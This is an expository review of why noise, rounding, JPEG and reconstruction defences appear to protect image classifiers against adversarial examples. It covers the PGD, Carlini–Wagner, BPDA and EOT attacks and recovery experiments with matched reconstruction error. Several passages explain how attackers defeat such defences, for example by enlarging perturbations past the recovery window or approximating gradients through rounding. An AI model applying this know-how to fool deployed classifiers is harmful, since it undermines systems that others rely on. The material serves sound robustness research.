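# Why noise and quantisation defences against adversarial examples appear to work

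## Adversarial images, the defences that undo them, and four explanations

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and showed that the changes have to be specific. When they added so much random noise to small pictures of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still labelled half of them correctly. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, found by optimisation, reduced accuracy to 0%.

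Researchers soon noticed that adding noise to an attacked image, rounding its pixel values, or compressing it can often restore the correct label, even when the person applying the fix knows nothing about the attack. There are several explanations of why this works, and they imply different levels of protection.

### From pixels to a label

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. (ImageNet, the larger benchmark, has 1,000 classes and far bigger pictures.) A neural-network classifier turns the list into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the largest number is the label. The decision boundary is the set of images on which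 the top two classes tie.

A perturbation is the difference between an adversarial image and the clean image it started from. Its size depends on the distance measure used. L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, and L-infinity distance is the largest single pixel difference. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, a common limit, has an L-infinity size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Neither measure matches human perception exactly.

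Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε × m × n. With n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 96m. Random noise is not aligned with the weights, so its contributions cancel on average. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

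### How an attack finds the image

To make an adversarial image, an attacker needs to know which way to change each pixel value. The loss used to train a network measures how far its output is from the right answer. The gradient of that loss with respect to the image shows whether raising each pixel value would make the answer worse. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε in the direction of that gradient's sign.

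Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker may use any image within L-infinity distance ε of the clean one, and begins at a random point in that region. Each round has two parts. The attacker computes the gradient at the current image and moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has strayed more than ε from its clean setting then goes back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. In symbols,

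xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ],

where xₜ is the image after t rounds, y the right label, L the loss and Π the projection. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. That conjecture assumes that the gradients are informative, an assumption that a defence can upset.

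PGD goes on raising the loss after the label has flipped, so it can end well inside the wrong region. A minimum-distance attack looks instead for the smallest perturbation that flips the label at all. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, find it by choosing the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f = max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ).

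The target is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. With κ = 0, the setting Carlini and Wagner used, f reaches its minimum as soon as the target class's score equals the highest score of any other class. Going further would enlarge the change without lowering f, so the search settles at the boundary or just past it. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target class leads by a margin, so the search makes a larger change and the classifier gets the image wrong with more confidence.

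Carlini and Wagner found a side effect of this economy. Their method treats pixel values as continuous, but an image file holds only 256 levels per colour. Rounding to those levels weakened some of their attacks, even though it wasn't meant as a defence. Where necessary, they restored these attacks by searching again over whole-number values.

### The defences and the puzzle

Defenders do the same kind of thing deliberately. They may add an independent random number to every pixel value, or quantise the values, which means rounding them to a coarser scale. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) kept 3 bits per colour, or 8 levels instead of 256. Defenders may also reconstruct the image with a denoiser, a compressor such as JPEG, or a generative model that has learned what photographs look like. Diffusion purification adds noise and then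 removes it with such a generative model. *NADD* (2026) reports 44.23% accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures with a version that amplifies the noise. In every case the classifier receives a changed image, and the reconstruction error is the distance between that image and the one the defender received.

Even the crudest of these operations work surprisingly well. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, used attacks to reduce a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.56% to 0%. They then restored it to about 85% with simple operations such as adding noise or coarsening the colours. They had tuned the attacks to keep the altered images as close as possible to the originals, without accounting for any defence. Even so, it is odd that random noise, which normally makes a picture worse, should restore so many correct labels.

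### Four explanations

One explanation is that the defence restores the image's natural structure. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a model that assigns a probability to any image and found that adversarial images typically scored several orders of magnitude below ordinary ones. They concluded that the classifier fails because its training never covered such improbable images, and their defence replaces each image with a more probable one nearby. If they are right, a defence should work better the more its output looks like real photographs. A stricter version also requires the output to be closer to the clean original. Adding noise without reconstructing the image should help little, since a noisy photograph is less natural than a clean one. But Song and colleagues also reported that random perturbations push images out of the training distribution while reducing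 accuracy far less, so improbability alone cannot explain what makes an image adversarial.

Dziedzic and Krishnan instead attribute the defences' apparent success to the fragility of the attack. An adversarial perturbation is a precise arrangement of small changes, and they propose that almost any further error of the right size disrupts it. Szegedy and colleagues had already described adversarial images as sitting in "pockets" that random sampling around a clean image rarely hits. An image in a narrow pocket should be easy to move out of it. On this account, the size of the error matters far more than its kind. Too little error leaves the attack intact, and too much makes the image unrecognisable to the classifier, so there should be a recovery window between the two. An attacker who pushes the image deeper into the wrong region should be able to close that window.

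A less favourable explanation is that the defence may only obstruct the attacker's search. Guo and colleagues presented this as a merit, and attributed the strength of their best defences to operations that are random and have no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treated the same properties as a warning sign of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that an attack needs but the adversarial images still exist. Rounding is the simplest case. It is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, similarly argue that randomness is the main source of that defence's strength. If obstructing the search explains all of the robustness, the robustness should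 vanish once the attacker has a good direction. But it cannot explain the recovery to 85%, because those attacks were complete before any defence was applied.

The last explanation is contraction. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) measures a contraction ratio, which is the distance between two nearby images after the defence divided by the distance before it. If the ratio is 0.25, a perturbation of length 1 reaches the classifier with length 0.25 and may no longer cross a decision boundary. The outputs for the clean and attacked images need to be close to each other, but not to the clean original. If this explanation is right, robustness should rise as the ratio falls, and should persist even when the attacker knows everything about the defence. Plain noise should provide no robustness this way, because adding the same noise to two images leaves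 their difference unchanged.

These accounts can all be partly true of the same defence. Rounding, for example, adds error to an image, removes the gradient, and sometimes maps two slightly different pixel values to the same level. The remaining question is how much each effect contributes to a given score, and the answer depends heavily on what the attacker knew.

### What the attacker knows

In an unaware attack, the attacker computes the adversarial image against the bare classifier and the defender applies the operation afterwards. The literature has no agreed name for this. Guo and colleagues call it gray-box, and Dziedzic and Krishnan call it non-adaptive. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, class it as black-box and use gray-box for an attacker who can run the defence but not differentiate it. An unaware attack is a weak test of security, and Carlini, Athalye and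 colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call resisting one an "absolute bare-minimum". It is still useful for studying mechanism, because the adversarial image stays fixed and any change in its label comes from the operation itself.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Two tools do most of the work.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with missing or useless gradients. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation is the identity, which treats the defence as if it changed nothing. For rounding, this means taking the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and applying it to the unrounded one. Athalye and colleagues found that these slightly wrong gradients still produce adversarial images over enough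 steps, provided that the defence's output stays close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this holds for blurring filters and JPEG but not for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images substantially. A failed identity-BPDA attack on a diffusion purifier is therefore poor evidence of robustness. Räber and colleagues also train a separate network to imitate the defence and take gradients through it.

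Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness in a defence. A gradient from one random draw of the defence may not help against the next draw, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws at each step. The resulting perturbation works reasonably well across draws, but it may not be the best one for the draw the defender makes at test time. Attacks on defences with no randomness do not need EOT, as *PurSAMERE* (2026) points out for deterministic purifiers.

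Adaptive attackers usually know the distribution of the defence's random numbers but not the numbers themselves. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep these numbers secret, much like a cryptographic key, if the defender draws fresh ones for each image. A fixed-randomness test gives the attacker the exact numbers that the defence will use, which makes the defence a deterministic function. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could get the numbers in practice by learning the seed of the random number generator. The test is mainly useful for diagnosis, because it separates the operation's effect on the image from the effect of uncertainty on the attacker's search for an adversarial example.

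A defence's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Yuezhang and Wei tested one diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 with the same perturbation limit each time. Its robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, was 71.9% against PGD, 59.3% against EOT and 23.7% when the randomness was fixed. A successful attack proves that an adversarial image exists, but an attack can also miss one that exists, so each score is an upper limit on the defence's true robustness. The fixed-randomness score also measures something narrower than the others, because the attacker has to beat one known random draw rather than whichever draw comes next.

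Taken in its pure form, each explanation predicts a different pattern across the tests:

| Explanation | Unaware attack | Adaptive attack, fresh randomness | Fixed randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to natural structure | Labels recover, best with a good image model | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| Fragile perturbation | Labels recover if the error is the right size | Accuracy collapses once the attacker goes deeper past the boundary | Accuracy collapses |
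| Obstacle to search | No prediction | Accuracy holds until the attacker finds useful gradients | Accuracy collapses |
| Contraction | Labels recover where the perturbation shrinks enough | Accuracy holds in part | Accuracy holds in part, more with a lower ratio |

It is hard to distinguish natural structure from contraction using attacks alone, because both explanations predict that some protection will remain even against a fully informed attacker. Telling them apart requires measuring how far the defence's output lies from the clean original, how realistic it looks, and how much of the difference between neighbouring images remains.

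## What noise, rounding and reconstruction do to an image and to a perturbation

Each defence is a function g that maps an image x to another image. Its reconstruction error is the length of g(x) − x. If the image already contains a perturbation δ, the part that remains after the defence is g(x + δ) − g(x). A defence with a large reconstruction error can leave the perturbation intact, and one with a small error can remove most of it.

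### Noise

If a defence adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of d pixel values, the average squared change per value is s², so the L2 error is about s√d. For a CIFAR-10 image √d is 55.4, so noise with s = 0.01925 (chosen to match the rounding example below) adds an error of 1.07. Because there are so many values, this error varies by only about 1% from one draw to the next.

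Adding noise to an image leaves the perturbation unchanged, because (x + δ + n) − (x + n) = δ for any noise n. Clipping the pixel values to between 0 and 1 alters the perturbation slightly in very dark and very bright pixels.

Noise doesn't bring an attacked image closer to its original either. Random noise in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so its component along δ has a standard deviation of only 0.019. An image attacked by moving every value by 8/255 is 1.74 from the clean one before the noise is added and about √(1.74² + 1.07²) = 2.04 from it afterwards. If the noise still restores the correct label, the reason must be how the classifier responds to the extra error.

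### Rounding

Rounding to evenly spaced levels, a distance D apart, moves each value by at most D/2. Call the range of values that round to one level a bin. If the original values are spread evenly within the bins, every error between −D/2 and D/2 is equally likely, and the mean squared error is

(1/D) ∫ u² du, taken from −D/2 to D/2, = D²/12.

The typical error per value is therefore D/√12, and the L2 error of the whole image is D√(d/12). For CIFAR-10, d/12 is 256, so the L2 error is 16D. With 16 levels, D is 1/15, or 17/255, and the L2 error is 1.07, the same as for Gaussian noise of scale 0.019. The two errors are distributed differently, though. Rounding to 16 levels moves no value by more than 0.033, while the largest of 3,072 Gaussian draws at that scale is typically around 0.07.

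Unlike noise, rounding changes the perturbation. If the attacker raises a pixel value by e, where e is smaller than the bin width D, the value either stays in its bin and the change disappears, or crosses into the next bin and the change becomes D. It crosses if it started within e of the bin's upper edge, which is true of a fraction e/D of evenly spread values. The mean change after rounding is therefore (e/D) × D = e, the same as before rounding. But the mean squared change is (e/D) × D² = eD, so the root-mean-square change rises from e to √(eD).

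With e = 8/255 and D = 17/255, a bin holds 17 whole-number positions, and 8 of them are close enough to the edge to cross. So 47% of values jump by 17/255, and the rest don't change at all. The L2 size of the perturbation grows by a factor of √(17/8), or 1.46. Coarser rounding moves fewer values but moves them further:

| Output levels | Bin width D | L2 error added to a clean CIFAR-10 image | Share of values that jump | L2 size of an 8/255 perturbation afterwards (1.74 before) |
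|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.2/255 | 0.52 | 97% | 1.76 |
| 16 | 17/255 | 1.07 | 47% | 2.53 |
| 8 | 36.4/255 | 2.29 | 22% | 3.71 |
| 4 | 85/255 | 5.33 | 9% | 5.67 |

The longer perturbation still contains the attacker's original pattern. Rounding adds scatter, which depends on which values sit near an edge. At 16 levels the scatter has an L2 size of 1.84. In Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum example, rounding leaves the average rise in the wrong score at 96m, and the scatter shifts it by only about 1.8m either way. Such a classifier would stay fooled unless the attack had stopped right at the decision boundary, where even a small shift can restore the correct classification.

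In a photograph, neighbouring pixels have related positions within their bins, which this arithmetic ignores. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) points out that rounding error follows local brightness and is therefore correlated across an area, which makes it less like random noise and more like an adversarial perturbation. For example, if every value in a flat patch of sky is 60 out of 255 and the levels are multiples of 17, the whole patch rounds to 68. If an attacker lowers the patch by one unit, to 59, it all rounds to 51, so a change too small to see becomes a step of 17. Raising the patch by 8 units has no effect. The method in that paper adds uniform noise half a bin wide before rounding, which softens these steps by making the output level near a bin edge partly random.

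### When rounding erases a perturbation

Rounding removes a small perturbation if the clean values already lie close to the output levels. If the levels are D apart and every clean value is within r of one, a change smaller than D/2 − r can't move any value into another bin, so the attacked image rounds to the same result as the clean one.

An ordinary image file meets this condition at 256 levels, because its values are already whole numbers. When the attacker saves the file, rounding removes changes of less than half a unit. This rounding weakened some of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, but they noted that it rarely affects a single-step attack that changes pixel values by 10% of their range.

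MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale handwritten digits, nearly meets the condition with just two levels. Most of its pixels are almost black or almost white, so r is close to 0 and D is 1. Rounding at the midpoint erases almost any change below 0.5, except in the grey pixels along the edges of strokes. By contrast, in a CIFAR-10 photograph rounded to 16 levels, half a bin is 8.5/255, so rounding erases a change of 8/255 in either direction only for values exactly on a level, about 1 in 17.

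Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, tested a defence of this kind, randomised discretisation, on both sorts of image. It adds a little Gaussian noise, sorts the image's pixels into k clusters by colour, then adds fresh noise and replaces each pixel with the nearest cluster centre. The levels therefore adapt to each image. On MNIST, with two clusters, accuracy was 98.57% on clean images, 94.56% when PGD could change every pixel by up to 0.24, and 62.09% when the limit was 0.32. Purely black and white pixels should survive a change of that size, so the losses presumably come from grey pixels and from the centres themselves, which the defence computes from the attacked image.

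On CIFAR-10 the same defence mostly failed. With ten clusters it classified 82.64% of clean images correctly, but only 40.68% under PGD with a limit of 4/255 and 19.77% at 8/255. Using 25 clusters raised clean accuracy to 86.34% but cut accuracy at 8/255 to 2.16%. The CIFAR-10 result is firmer than the MNIST result, because a stronger attack might still lower the MNIST scores.

The theory behind the defence also depends on how differently it treats the two images. Dong and Mao restate a theorem for a system that classifies an image t times with fresh randomness and takes the most frequent label. Let q be

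½ × (margin)² − KL(clean, attacked).

The margin is the classifier's probability lead for the correct class on the quantised clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far apart the probability distributions over possible quantised versions of the clean and attacked images are. If the quantised clean image gets the right label and q is not negative, then with c classes the majority label is correct with probability at least 1 − c·exp(−2tq²). Reconstruction error doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because too much of it would make the clean image's label wrong or shrink the margin.

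Single pixels of a photograph rarely form well-separated clusters, but small patches have more structure. Dong and Mao therefore clustered patches and blended the overlapping results. With 4-by-4 patches and 25 clusters, they reported 77.57% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 68.04% against PGD at 8/255. They attribute the gain mainly to cluster centres that barely move when someone perturbs the image. But accuracy was still 62.04% at 16/255, and such a slow decline can also be a sign that PGD wasn't getting useful gradients through the clustering step.

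### JPEG as rounding in another set of coordinates

JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns rather than pixel values. The encoder separates brightness from colour, cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values in a block as 64 coefficients. One coefficient gives the block's average, and the others give the strengths of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies by the same step size. The steps are larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice, and a quality setting scales the table.

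With the usual scaling, the transform preserves L2 length, so the earlier formulas still hold with the step size in place of D. But the fine-pattern coefficients of photographs cluster around zero, which is an output level. A photograph can therefore meet the condition in its frequencies even though it fails it in its pixel values, and rounding then removes small perturbations of those coefficients. Rounding also removes real fine detail, so JPEG's error depends on the picture and is small for a clear sky but large for fur or grass.

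How much of a perturbation JPEG removes depends on the perturbation's frequencies. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a study of perturbations that protect personal photos from image generators, found that at quality 50 the finest patterns kept 15–20% of their magnitude, while the block average kept about 95%. An attacker can therefore preserve more of the perturbation by putting it into coarser patterns, as the method in that study learns to do.

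Even attacks that aren't designed to survive JPEG change more than fine patterns. In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that single-step gradient attacks on ImageNet pictures spread the perturbation almost randomly over all 64 frequencies. Standard JPEG leaves much of this perturbation in place. At quality 50, the attack success rate was still 62%, and accuracy on clean images was about 8% lower than at quality 100.

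They also worked out how large a step would guarantee that rounding removes the perturbation. If no pixel moves by more than ε, no coefficient moves by more than 8ε. A coefficient that starts on an output level returns to it if the step is larger than twice that, or 16ε. For ε = 8/255, the step would have to exceed 128 on the 0–255 scale, which is enough to destroy most of the picture. The 8ε bound is a worst case, and a perturbation with random signs changes a typical coefficient by only about ε. But a clean coefficient that starts between two levels has the same problem as in pixel rounding, because a small change can move it across the rounding boundary and create a larger error than the attacker's.

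Their remedy is to round the image twice. The camera rounds the coefficients to the output levels when it takes the picture, and the defender rounds them again with the same steps just before classification. The second rounding removes any small change an attacker made in between. The first rounding creates the clustering that photographs lack, but it requires the defender to process the image before the attacker does.

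Rounding can remove a perturbation without restoring the original image. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021), which designs its own JPEG step sizes, notes that rounding can't fully recover the original coefficient even when it eliminates the perturbation. The clean and attacked images then produce the same output, which differs somewhat from the original photograph.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from random-looking error that the perturbation has gone. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) compared the pixel changes in poisoned training images before and after JPEG compression at quality 25. In a histogram, the changes formed two peaks before compression and a single bell-shaped hump afterwards. The paper concludes that random compression error had replaced the designed signal. A histogram can't establish that, because it doesn't record where in the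 image each change occurs. Adding enough unrelated error to an intact perturbation would also merge the two peaks into one. A more direct test is to compare the compressed clean image with the compressed attacked one, so that the compression error they share cancels.

### Smoothing, patches and autoencoders

Total variation minimisation rebuilds an image from a random sample of its pixels. Guo and colleagues discarded pixel values with probability one-half and then looked for the image z that minimises

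‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖ + λ · TV(z).

Here M is 1 for the values they kept and 0 for the rest, so the first term penalises departures from the kept values only. TV sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ, which they set to 0.03, controls how strongly the method favours smoothness. The discarded values have no influence, so any part of the perturbation in them is removed. The smoothness term suppresses isolated jumps among the values that remain.

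Guo and colleagues say the defence works because perturbations tend to be small and localised. This only partly fits the attacks they display, since a gradient-sign attack changes nearly every pixel. The method penalises variation, and shifting a whole region by the same amount adds variation only at the region's border, so a smooth perturbation can pass through nearly intact. In their example images, the method almost removed the perturbation from plain backgrounds but altered real structure in textured areas.

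Their other reconstruction method, image quilting, replaces each 5-by-5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches cut from clean ImageNet pictures. This time, the differences between the quilted clean image and the quilted attacked image appeared smaller in the textured areas. Quilting is a form of rounding, with the database patches as the levels. The perturbation disappears wherever a clean patch and its attacked version have the same nearest match, but it may grow where their matches differ. The replacement patch comes from a real photograph but isn't necessarily close to the original patch.

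An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. The simplest kind is linear, and keeps k of the d directions in which an image can vary and drops the others. Its error is the part of the image in the dropped directions, so it reproduces familiar kinds of picture well and unusual ones badly. A perturbation also loses its component in those directions. If a linear autoencoder keeps a tenth of the directions, a random perturbation keeps about √(1/10), or 32%, of its length. An adversarial perturbation isn't random, and it would lose nothing if it lay entirely within the kept directions. Nonlinear autoencoders can also stretch some differences between images, so their reconstruction error is a poor predictor of how much of a perturbation will get through.

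### Rounding inside the network

Engineers also quantise the classifier itself, usually to make it smaller and faster. They may round its weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the numbers each layer computes from the image and passes on). This differs from rounding the pixels and can have the opposite effect.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured the difference between clean and attacked images after a network's first layer, with and without rounding the activations to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the difference for the smallest attacks but increased it once the pixel perturbation exceeded about 3/255. The reduction plausibly occurred because the first layer sets negative results to exactly zero, so many activations already equal a value that rounding can produce. If the activations had been evenly spread, rounding would have increased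 the difference even for the smallest attacks.

Later layers make this worse because they tend to amplify the difference before the next rounding step. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the constant for a stack of layers can be as large as the product of the individual ones. Ten layers that each stretch by a factor of 1.2 could stretch a difference about sixfold, so a perturbation that is harmlessly small at the pixels may cross several bins in a deep layer. Rounding errors inside the network grow in the same way. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) defines amplification as the relative change in the logits per unit of relative change in the input, and models its growth as a power of the number of layers.

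Lin and colleagues found that rounding activations made a CIFAR-10 network less accurate under attack. Against single gradient steps of 8/255, its accuracy was 39.3% at full precision, 30.2% with 5-bit activations and 14.1% with 3-bit ones, although 5-bit rounding barely reduced its accuracy on clean images. They then trained networks with a penalty that held each layer's Lipschitz constant near 1. With the strongest penalty in that comparison, accuracy under attack was 49.1% at full precision and 51.8% at 5 bits, so rounding now helped slightly. Against PGD, a stronger attack, their method raised accuracy only from 1% to 4% at 8/255.

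In other experiments, low precision helped, mainly against small perturbations. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that rounding activations to 2 bits improved robustness to PGD by 33.47% when perturbations were limited to 1/255, while rounding the weights improved it by 7.31%. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit ImageNet classifiers kept more accuracy than full-precision ones under weak attacks but lost accuracy faster as the attacks grew stronger.

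Their results also depended on when the rounding began. At a perturbation limit of 0.03, PGD reduced accuracy to 3.21% for a full-precision network and 8.32% for a network rounded after training. A network trained with rounding kept 52.64%, and low precision alone can't explain that gap. Guesmi and colleagues say that rounding distorts the gradients, which makes it hard to know how much of the 52.64% is real protection.

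Attacks that avoid the quantised network's own gradients help to show how much of quantisation's benefit is genuine. *David and Goliath* (2024) computed adversarial images on full-precision networks and gave them to 8-bit versions. For one group of attacks, these images were more effective than attacking the 8-bit networks directly, and cut one network's accuracy to 29.90%. But the study also found that attacks without gradients needed larger perturbations at lower precision, which suggests that some of the benefit is genuine. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked 8-bit networks on small devices by training a substitute network and using its gradients. They argue that conventional attacks had made these devices look safer than they are.

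Lin and colleagues found an especially clear case of gradient masking when they re-tested an earlier defence that passes activations through a smooth, flattening function before rounding them to 2 bits. The network scored 71.03% against PGD using its own gradients and 61.57% against images made for a different network. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the higher score against PGD came from masked gradients.

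Guesmi and colleagues also tried adversarial patches, which change a small square of the image drastically instead of changing every pixel slightly. They made the patches on full-precision CIFAR-10 networks and tested them at lower precision. One type fooled a full-precision network 87.17% of the time and its 2-bit version 76.67% of the time. Another type's success rate fell from 95.71% to 48.90%. Changes this large cross many bins, so rounding is unlikely to erase them, though it can still alter how later layers process them.

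## Recovery tests with defences matched for reconstruction error

A recovery test generates adversarial images with an attack that ignores the defence, then counts how many regain their correct label after the defence processes them. Hidden gradients can't explain the result, but the defence may have either removed the perturbation or disrupted it with added error. Comparing very different defences that add the same amount of error is one way to separate these possibilities.

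### Early recovery rates

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added Gaussian noise to attacked images or blurred them. They hoped to push the images out of the network's blind spots, which they initially assumed to be small. Neither reduced the error rate to its level on clean images.

Later tests had better results. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked ImageNet pictures with a single gradient step of 1/255, which cut accuracy from 58% to 23%. JPEG compression at quality 75 raised it to 48%. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) replaced each pixel of an attacked image with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. This raised accuracy from almost 0% to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% on the original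 images.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, rounded CIFAR-10 images to 4 bits per colour, or 16 levels. This restored the correct label for 84% of images attacked with Carlini and Wagner's L2 method and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues used a classifier that was 76% accurate on clean images. When they averaged its predictions over 30 random crops of each attacked image, it classified 40–60% of the images correctly. With total variation minimisation or quilting, the figure was 30–40%.

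These researchers mostly explained recovery by saying that the defences remove the perturbation. Dziugaite and colleagues noted that ImageNet consists of JPEG files, so its photographs all lie within the limited set of images that JPEG can produce. They suggested that a perturbation moves an image out of this set and that compressing the image again brings it back. Xu and colleagues thought that rounding and smoothing remove unnecessary detail that an attacker can exploit. Guo and colleagues concluded that their transformations remove part of the perturbation.

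Recovery rates alone can't show why a defence works, because each defence also added error, and the amount differed between defences. The classifier's training matters too. Guo and colleagues had trained their network on random crops but not on the other transformations. When they trained new networks on transformed images, recovery improved greatly, and quilting defeated 80–90% of the attacks. But they had computed those attacks on the original network, so some of the improvement may come from changing the classifier.

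### One scale for every defence

Dziedzic and Krishnan compared defences by their average reconstruction error, measured in L2 distance. They treated each defence as a noisy channel, a communications engineering term for a link that delivers an altered version of its input.

They proposed that a channel can restore the label of an attacked image even when the channel's error is much larger than the attacker's perturbation. To test this, they attacked the CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set, using one classifier for each. The attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, were both tuned for small perturbations and reduced accuracy to 0% on both datasets.

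They then applied five defences at a range of strengths:

- Frequency compression rewrites the image as a sum of waves and discards the finest ones.
- Singular value compression breaks the image into simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers, and keeps the strongest.
- Colour-depth reduction rounds the pixel values.
- Uniform noise adds a random number to each value, with every number in a fixed range equally likely.
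- Gaussian noise draws those numbers from a bell curve.

Dziedzic and Krishnan plotted accuracy against reconstruction error for each defence. The best settings restored accuracy to the 85% mentioned earlier on CIFAR-10 and to about 70% on ImageNet, where accuracy on clean images was 76.13%. Both recovered roughly nine-tenths of the accuracy lost to the attacks. The defences' curves were nearly identical and peaked at about the same error.

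At equal reconstruction error, frequency compression and singular value compression recovered about as many labels as noise did. If the defences worked by restoring natural structure, the two compressors should have recovered more. Photographs concentrate most of their strength in coarse waves and a few dominant patterns. Unlike noise, both compressors preserve much of this structure and discard any part of the perturbation that lies in finer patterns.

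The distribution of the error didn't seem to matter much either. For one ImageNet picture, Dziedzic and Krishnan plotted histograms of the pixel changes made by six defences, the five above plus Laplace noise, which produces more very small and very large values than Gaussian noise. The histograms had quite different shapes, but all six defences restored the correct label.

When the experiment was repeated on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, defences again worked within a limited range of error, this time between L2 distances of 0.7 and 1.6. The effect therefore isn't specific to photographs.

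The high recovery rate from noise also implies that the decision boundary must curve around the attacked images, with the correct class on most sides. Dziedzic and Krishnan classified each of 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images 128 times with fresh uniform noise and took the most frequent label. Accuracy came within three points of its level on clean images. If the boundary near an attacked image were flat, noise would be as likely to push the image away from the boundary as towards it. One random draw would then restore the correct label less than half the time, and a majority vote over many draws would almost never restore it. Dziedzic and Krishnan's measurements of gradients and curvature also suggest that the wrong labels are unstable.

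### The recovery window and how an attacker closes it

Every defence in the comparison had a best strength, as the idea of a recovery window predicts. Dziedzic and Krishnan traced the window for one ImageNet picture. They attacked the picture with the Carlini–Wagner method, added Gaussian noise at increasing strengths, and classified it 100 times at each strength. As the noise grew, the most common label changed from the attacker's class to the correct one and then to an unrelated class. They repeated this with larger perturbations. The window was wide for the smallest perturbation and narrowed as the perturbation grew, until it disappeared. At that point, any noise strong enough to disrupt the attack also stopped the classifier from recognising the object, although a person still couldn't see the perturbation.

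An attacker can therefore defeat these defences without knowing which one is in use, by changing the input somewhat more than is needed to fool the undefended classifier. Dziedzic and Krishnan also showed that attacks built against one defence often work against others.

An earlier experiment found the same pattern with two compressors. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taskaya-Temizel (2018) compared JPEG with JPEG2000, which uses wavelets (short, localised wave patterns) instead of JPEG's block-by-block transform. They matched the two by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends only on the mean squared error, so equal ratios mean equal L2 error. The table converts their ratios into a typical error per pixel value and gives accuracy on 1,000 attacked ImageNet pictures. The iterated attack repeats the single gradient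 step, like PGD without the random start.

| Typical error per value | Single step of 5/255: JPEG / JPEG2000 | Single step of 10/255: JPEG / JPEG2000 | Iterated attack, limit 15/255: JPEG / JPEG2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/255 | 36.9% / 37.8% | 26.0% / 26.5% | 3.1% / 4.5% |
| 10/255 | 50.2% / 49.0% | 31.9% / 34.6% | 22.9% / 16.4% |
| 14/255 | 49.9% / 57.7% | 45.7% / 43.6% | 45.2% / 42.9% |
| 18/255 | 37.9% / 51.3% | 41.5% / 47.3% | 39.3% / 46.1% |

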